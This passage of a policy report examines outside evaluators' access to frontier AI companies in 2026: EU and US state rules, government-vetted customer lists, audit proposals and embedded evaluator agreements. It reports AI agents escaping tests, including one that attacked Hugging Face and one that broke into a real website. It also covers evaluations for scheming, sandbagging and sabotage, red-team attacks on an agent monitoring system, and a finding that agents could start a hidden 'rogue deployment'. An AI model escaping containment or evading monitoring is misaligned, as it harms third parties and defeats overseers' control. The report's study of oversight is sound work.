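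Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar incident in September, also during testing, and that legal experts were questioning how far the EU's powers extend. One likely difficulty is that the code ties outside evaluation to a model's release, so an agent that breaks out during development can do damage before any outside evaluator has seen it.

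The requests show that the AI Office is checking on external evaluation, but not that any evaluator has received better access. According to Gao, the Office has also opened a complaint channel where anyone, including people without access, can report a suspected breach by a developer.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53 was the first of three similar state laws on frontier AI. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, and gives government bodies power to check the companies' claims (Ziosi and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The details of the New York and Illinois laws below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

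| Law | Takes effect | What large developers must do | Outsiders it admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days | None |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Make similar disclosures and undergo an independent audit every year | The auditor |

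The California and New York laws require companies to disclose information but give researchers no right to test anything. Published frameworks are still useful because outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it visibly does. But companies write the frameworks themselves, and a regulator may learn little from companies' own accounts, as the seed companies' reports to EPA on Bt corn show. Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

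Illinois goes further by requiring an outside audit. If the law works like most audit requirements, the company will hire the auditor, who will check whether it has kept its commitments. An auditor may see internal records that no academic could, but an audit is narrower than research. A scientist who suspects a new kind of failure cannot use the audit to look for it, and an auditor who notices something odd may lack the authority to investigate it or publish it.

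### How Washington chose customers

The federal restrictions grew out of Anthropic's warning earlier in 2026 that its Mythos model was so good at finding software flaws that hackers could use it as a weapon. Officials feared attacks on critical computer networks. In early June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the order described companies' participation as voluntary.

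Later that month the administration ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two models it had unveiled days before, Mythos 5 and a version with more safeguards called Fable 5. To comply, Anthropic took both offline for everyone. On 26 June OpenAI announced that only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. Hours later Anthropic said the government would let it restore Mythos 5 to a small group of "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", but Fable 5 stayed offline.

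In July CNBC reported that the government now had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, the companies' own programmes for sharing their strongest cybersecurity models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays the report and adds that the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

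The restrictions on general users did not last. By November, Anthropic was selling a newer version, Fable 5.2, to the public and taking applications for Mythos 5.2 from organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

News coverage of these events dealt with customers and competition, and it documented no study that the restrictions had stopped. The restrictions must have excluded some researchers, since nobody outside Anthropic could run new tests on Fable 5 while it was offline. Even if Anthropic had found a way to ban foreign nationals without shutting the models down, the ban would have been awkward for any university laboratory with foreign students. But a gap of a few weeks probably harmed research less than a missed planting season harmed the entomologists' work. A lasting system of government-approved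 lists would do much more harm than this gap did.

The shutdown also made the government's reasons harder to check. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, said that almost nobody in the field believed there was "any factual basis for this action". He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer, and found no risks that other public models did not also pose. He may well have been right, but his judgement relied on research by a company with a stake in Anthropic, and other experts could not repeat the tests while the model was offline.

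There is a reasonable case for a short delay. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, letting defenders use it first gives them time to fix those flaws, and officials may know about threats they cannot discuss in public. The way the administration chose who got access is harder to defend. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." The European code lets companies pick evaluators but at least makes them publish their criteria. OpenAI went along with the administration's arrangement but said it should not become "the long-term default".

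### Proposals for a lasting right to audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* offers the fullest plan for making outside scrutiny less dependent on the goodwill of companies or officials. Private auditors would use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims. They would examine the whole company, including its security, decision-making and the models it uses only internally. Access to those internal models would help close the gap in the European code, because auditors could examine how a developer contains its agents during testing.

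The plan distinguishes four levels of assurance, which describe how much confidence a finished audit deserves, whereas AL1 to AL3 describe what an evaluator can see. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential material and take less on trust. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, so the plan recommends that frontier developers generally meet the first level and that the leading companies reach the second soon. An audit's conclusions would expire once its main assumptions stopped being true, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger another review.

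To keep auditors honest, the plan proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom that their auditors had failed to stop. It inspects the firms that audit public companies and can punish those that do poor work. The AI version would be a nonprofit that could strike off bad auditors, and the government would have final approval of its standards. A separate accreditation programme would certify auditors at different levels and in different specialties. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.

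Even with an oversight board, developers may still pay their own auditors. An auditor that earned $4 million a year from each of five developers would lose a fifth of its income if a harsh report lost it one client. If the developers instead each paid $4 million into a common fund, and an independent body assigned the audits, the report would not reduce the auditor's income. Guillemaud and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for research on Bt crops. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, but does not settle on a scheme of this kind.

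The plan also recommends "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith research and auditing. If these were law, a company could not withdraw the protection after an embarrassing result, as it could with the voluntary promises that some companies have made. The law would also need to override contracts, or AI companies could cancel the protection in their terms of service, as seed companies did with the 1970 research exemption. The plan would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and it warns against leaving a "liability gap". For instance, an auditor who carelessly leaked a model's weights should still be liable for the damage.

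Of these proposals, the safe harbor would help university scientists most. The others would mainly create a profession of accredited auditors, who would see more than any academic but would be few and would work within a set scope.

### Cost, security and capture

The objection about cost is partly about staff, because someone at the company has to set up secure access, answer questions and supervise visits, often in the busy weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues reply that common standards would save both sides from negotiating every evaluation from scratch, and that companies could appoint one person to deal with evaluators, as firms in other industries do. These are good answers for companies as rich as OpenAI and Google but weaker ones for small developers, although the European code lets small developers ask the AI Office for help. Neither measure would increase the number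 of qualified evaluators, and a legal duty to hire from a very small pool could lead to hurried, superficial audits.

Security is a more serious problem. An evaluator with deep access could leak trade secrets or ways around a model's safeguards, and one who works for several developers might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues point to ordinary precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file opened, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. Agents escaped from tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 2026, so a small outside laboratory might not contain them either. The safest solution is probably to test the most dangerous models on the developer's own hardware, which the European code permits, but the evaluators then have to trust the company not to monitor their work.

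Capture, in which the people who are supposed to check an industry come to serve it, is the hardest objection to answer because so few people have the necessary expertise and they move between organizations. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third California's emergency services office. Nothing suggests that these moves affected the report, but they show why auditors might hesitate to offend a future employer. Waiting periods would help but would discourage some good candidates. Supporters of more audits can have interests of their own, too. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work for organizations that evaluate AI systems and might gain business if audits became compulsory.

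Politicians could capture an oversight body as well. The proposed board would need government approval for its standards, and in June 2026 the government was approving OpenAI's customers by name. An administration that disliked an auditor might try to use the board against it. The risk would be smaller if officials could approve only standards that applied to every auditor, and if auditors could appeal the loss of their accreditation in court.

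## Evaluators inside AI companies, and the short tests that came before

AI developers invited outsiders to test unreleased models before any law or code called for it. These were often short tests of a nearly finished model, on terms the developer set. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of several tests, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as employees.

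### A few days before release

OpenAI has used outside testers since GPT-4, which it released in 2023. One of them was ARC Evals, now an independent nonprofit called METR. ARC Evals warned that it could not reliably judge the released model's dangerous abilities without testing the final version and doing its own retraining. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, which quotes this warning, describes METR's early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as "informal" and calls for formal arrangements in which companies commit to giving access.

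By 2025 the tests were broader. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside teams examined whether GPT-5 could work alone on long tasks, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory experiments or hack computer systems. Some teams tested a version with fewer safeguards, and several could read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. But evaluators often had little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

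OpenAI's testers signed non-disclosure agreements, and the company has published excerpts from its contracts. Testers could use their results for non-commercial research but had to submit every publication to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing". OpenAI said it checked these publications for confidential information and factual errors. It named three reports that it had cleared, by METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular, but a list of cleared reports can't show whether OpenAI rejected others.

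The contract also made a model's outputs confidential until OpenAI released the model. If a tester found something so alarming that OpenAI shelved the model, the tester would need OpenAI's written permission to tell anyone why. The scientists who said that Pioneer's experimental corn had killed lady beetles were in a similar position.

OpenAI offered to pay all its testers, in money or free use of its models, and some declined the payment. The company said payment never depended on the results.

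Tests of this kind produce useful comparisons. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that looked for strategic deception and sabotage. Apollo found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models, which is reassuring only if those models were safe enough.

Apollo itself thought the usual method, testing the final version shortly before release, was inadequate. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A company may have been using the model internally for months, so the model could already have done harm there. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo argued that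 a test of the final version could not have caught the agent that attacked Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

### When outside tests went wrong

Outside testing also carries risks. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) described two incidents in which its models went beyond the limits of tests run by its partners.

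The UK AI Security Institute was testing models' hacking skills on simulated networks. It had given the models live internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure their underlying ability. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest a model from another company. The institute said one possible cause was that it had not told the models exactly how they could use the internet. It detected the activity three days after the tests started and contained it within about an hour.

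The other incident was at Irregular, which meant to keep its test offline but set it up incorrectly. A fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and the model broke into that site.

OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with testers on the scope of risky tests, when it allows internet access or weaker safeguards, and when a tester must stop. Stricter rules seem justified, although they could give a company more say over what outsiders test.

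Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to the account it used for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Such incidents strengthen the case for running dangerous tests on the developer's own computers, although OpenAI's computers failed to contain the agent that attacked Hugging Face.

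### Deeper access in small steps

Some evaluators were already getting more access. In October 2025 Anthropic let METR check its argument that two Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the company shared its report both with and without redactions. A reviewer who sees both versions can tell the public whether the redacted passages matter.

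In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's five redactions to a report on Claude Opus 4.6. It judged that publishing the passages would have harmed the company somewhat without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it had a reservation about one of them. It also corrected some of Anthropic's stated reasons. For example, Anthropic had cut one passage to protect intellectual property, but METR found that the passage was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property.

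In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the company's models posed little risk of catastrophe by automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report. It published its original review alongside an updated one and explained the differences. This is good evidence that an invited evaluator could criticise Anthropic in public, and the company continued to work with METR afterwards.

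METR also tried short stays inside companies. In March, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI and reported in October that they had also found new weaknesses. Testing a finished chatbot would not have uncovered these flaws, because customers don't interact with the monitoring systems.

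For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main finding, which is that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without people's knowledge. METR got four competitors into one study, which the corn entomologists often could not do. But the companies kept some control over the evidence. METR wrote a private report for each one, and each could then approve which of its non-public evidence METR published.

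### The pledges of September 2026

The attack on Hugging Face made these experiments a public issue. In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained models as well as the finished products. Amodei wanted every frontier company to do the same and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

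Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Companies including Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as a promise to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. As described, this is a much weaker commitment than Amodei and Altman had made, and a company could arguably meet it with ordinary tests before release.

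Anthropic's first partner was the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) says that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack the models to find flaws, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

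On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four partners in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, is checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, is helping to monitor and debug training.

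### What the contracts allow

The agreements differ considerably in how much they let evaluators see and publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe them from the evaluators' side. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms from OpenAI and Apollo. Sizov's *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood" with employee-level access* (2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch, also gives Anthropic's terms for METR.

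| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | A team whose members OpenAI must approve |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Systems open to them | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected training data, test results, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour | Selected alignment tests, many transcripts, and documents arguing that models are safe |
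| Unreleased models | The pledge covers models still in training | Selected models and versions saved during training | At least one, but Transluce may not publish results about it |
| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else who approaches it | None listed |
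| What the company may redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to describe the limits | METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo may explain how redactions and gaps in access affect its conclusions | Transluce may say whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and will report which requests OpenAI refused |

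None of the three gives the company an outright veto over publication. In OpenAI's case, this is a clear improvement on the 2025 contract, which required the company's written approval for everything. A company with a right to redact can still remove the evidence for a finding, but readers will at least know that something is missing.

Apollo has an unusual rule on publishing what it hears in conversation. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and careless remarks, but an employee's warning may never reach the public if no records support it.

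The ban on publishing results about internal-only models seems harder to justify, since the risk from such models was a main reason Apollo gave for embedding evaluators. If Transluce finds that the worst deception occurs in a model OpenAI has not released, its public report will have to leave that out. The full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redaction that OpenAI's staff and executives have not resolved. The entomologists never had anyone to appeal to, but the committee is part of the OpenAI organisation rather than an outside judge.

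Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's published standard on minimum conditions for outside evaluators. If other evaluators do the same, readers will more easily compare access at different companies. Seed companies' blanket agreements were often secret, which made such comparisons very difficult.

METR's agreement with OpenAI covers a single training run at first, but within that run METR can set its own priorities and change direction as it learns more. The entomologists had wanted a similar freedom to follow up unexpected results. OpenAI will let METR sample saved versions of the model and read records of its behaviour. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second study, of how well OpenAI's monitoring works.

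Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make training safer, although Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns.

The payment terms vary too. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI, which will cover computing costs and provide equipment and desks. METR took no money from Anthropic for the assessment it published in November, though it used the company's models for free. Anthropic is, however, funding Accenture's work directly.

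### METR's report on Anthropic

The most important result of this deeper access so far is an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. They also interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times. The work began a month before Amodei's pledge.

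METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' skill at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relied mainly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. On that index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said the lower figure might be either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because Anthropic's models are less specialised for benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

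It also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the rate of progress has doubled, other causes, such as more computing power, would account for the remaining 20 percent of the increase. On a simple reading, Anthropic would then be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's extra help.

Private access also showed METR that Anthropic had been less sure than it sounded in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded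 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Outsiders with only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to 2, although the public statement was not false.

METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

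The public could not check most of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

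Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, a much broader category than those it had announced in October. METR began the work in August, so an earlier agreement may have applied. METR's next reports should show whether the narrower terms make much difference.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the report still raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and that some people called for new regulation. In Britain, Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions.

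Anthropic refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White (2026) also accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

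Anthropic's reason is serious. If the redacted evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could worsen the problem METR was studying. That is a stronger argument than the seed companies had for blocking comparisons of corn already on sale. But a parliamentary committee could perhaps have read the evidence in confidence, and the letter gives no reason why that would be unsafe.

The report is also a weak test of whether Anthropic would allow unfavorable findings to be published. A finding that a company is improving its models twice as fast as before may alarm regulators, but it may also impress customers. METR's critical review in May is better evidence of METR's freedom to publish.

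### Is this the access of an employee?

Critics accept that OpenAI has done something useful but say it is not what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She thought such interviews especially valuable because employees "help you find your blind spots". None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

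The evaluators do not really dispute this. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Mowshowitz himself welcomed the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, and he thought well of all four partners. But he noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He took this as a sign that the company was retreating from that pledge.

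OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not already on the approved list, and can ask the company to confirm what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Evaluators can have deep access to the systems they are studying and still be unable to look elsewhere. These terms may work well for an evaluator who already suspects a problem in one training run, but an evaluator who wants to find out what the company has overlooked needs to be able to explore freely.

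Anthropic's terms for METR come closer to the promise. METR's staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. But they are only six people in a large company, so they rely on employees to point out much of what matters.

### Ties, money and the power to say no

Even with full access, evaluators may be too close to the people they are judging. Gyges argued in September that METR was not meaningfully independent of Anthropic, had too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant would normally have to step aside after living with or dating someone at the company under audit.

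This is a fair worry, and declining payment does not address friendships. But in such a small field, strict rules could exclude many of the best evaluators, as EPA's rules did with entomologists. Gyges went further and wrote that relying on METR looked like an attempt to evade oversight. That is hard to accept, because METR had publicly faulted Anthropic's risk report four months earlier.

METR is not short of money from other sources. In August it reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which it planned to spend partly on risk assessments and on investigating AI incidents. It could survive financially without Anthropic's cooperation, but losing access would end much of the research it most wants to do. Ken Ostlie was in the same situation, because the seed companies paid for little of his work but controlled the seed.

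Accenture has more obvious commercial ties. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, when Anthropic hired it as an evaluator. A harsh report could therefore damage a relationship that Accenture's other business partly relies on. In October Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it may not need Anthropic's fees, but it is less clear that it is operationally independent.

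Anthropic had conceded the point about funding when it announced the deal. It said the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, and that it was paying directly because neither arrangement existed. Anthropic could help create a pooled fund with its competitors, so this excuse should weaken with time.

Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it might still sell itself to OpenAI one day, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms.

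Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Embedded work is hard to repeat because few other people can see the same systems. One remedy would be to give a second evaluator the same evidence and let it reach its own conclusion. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which should help it compare them, but its mistakes or blind spots could also affect what the public learns about two of the leading developers.

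Gyges' argument about authority is the hardest to answer. Bank supervisors have legal authority, so a bank cannot dismiss one who becomes inconvenient. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during its six weeks there, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.
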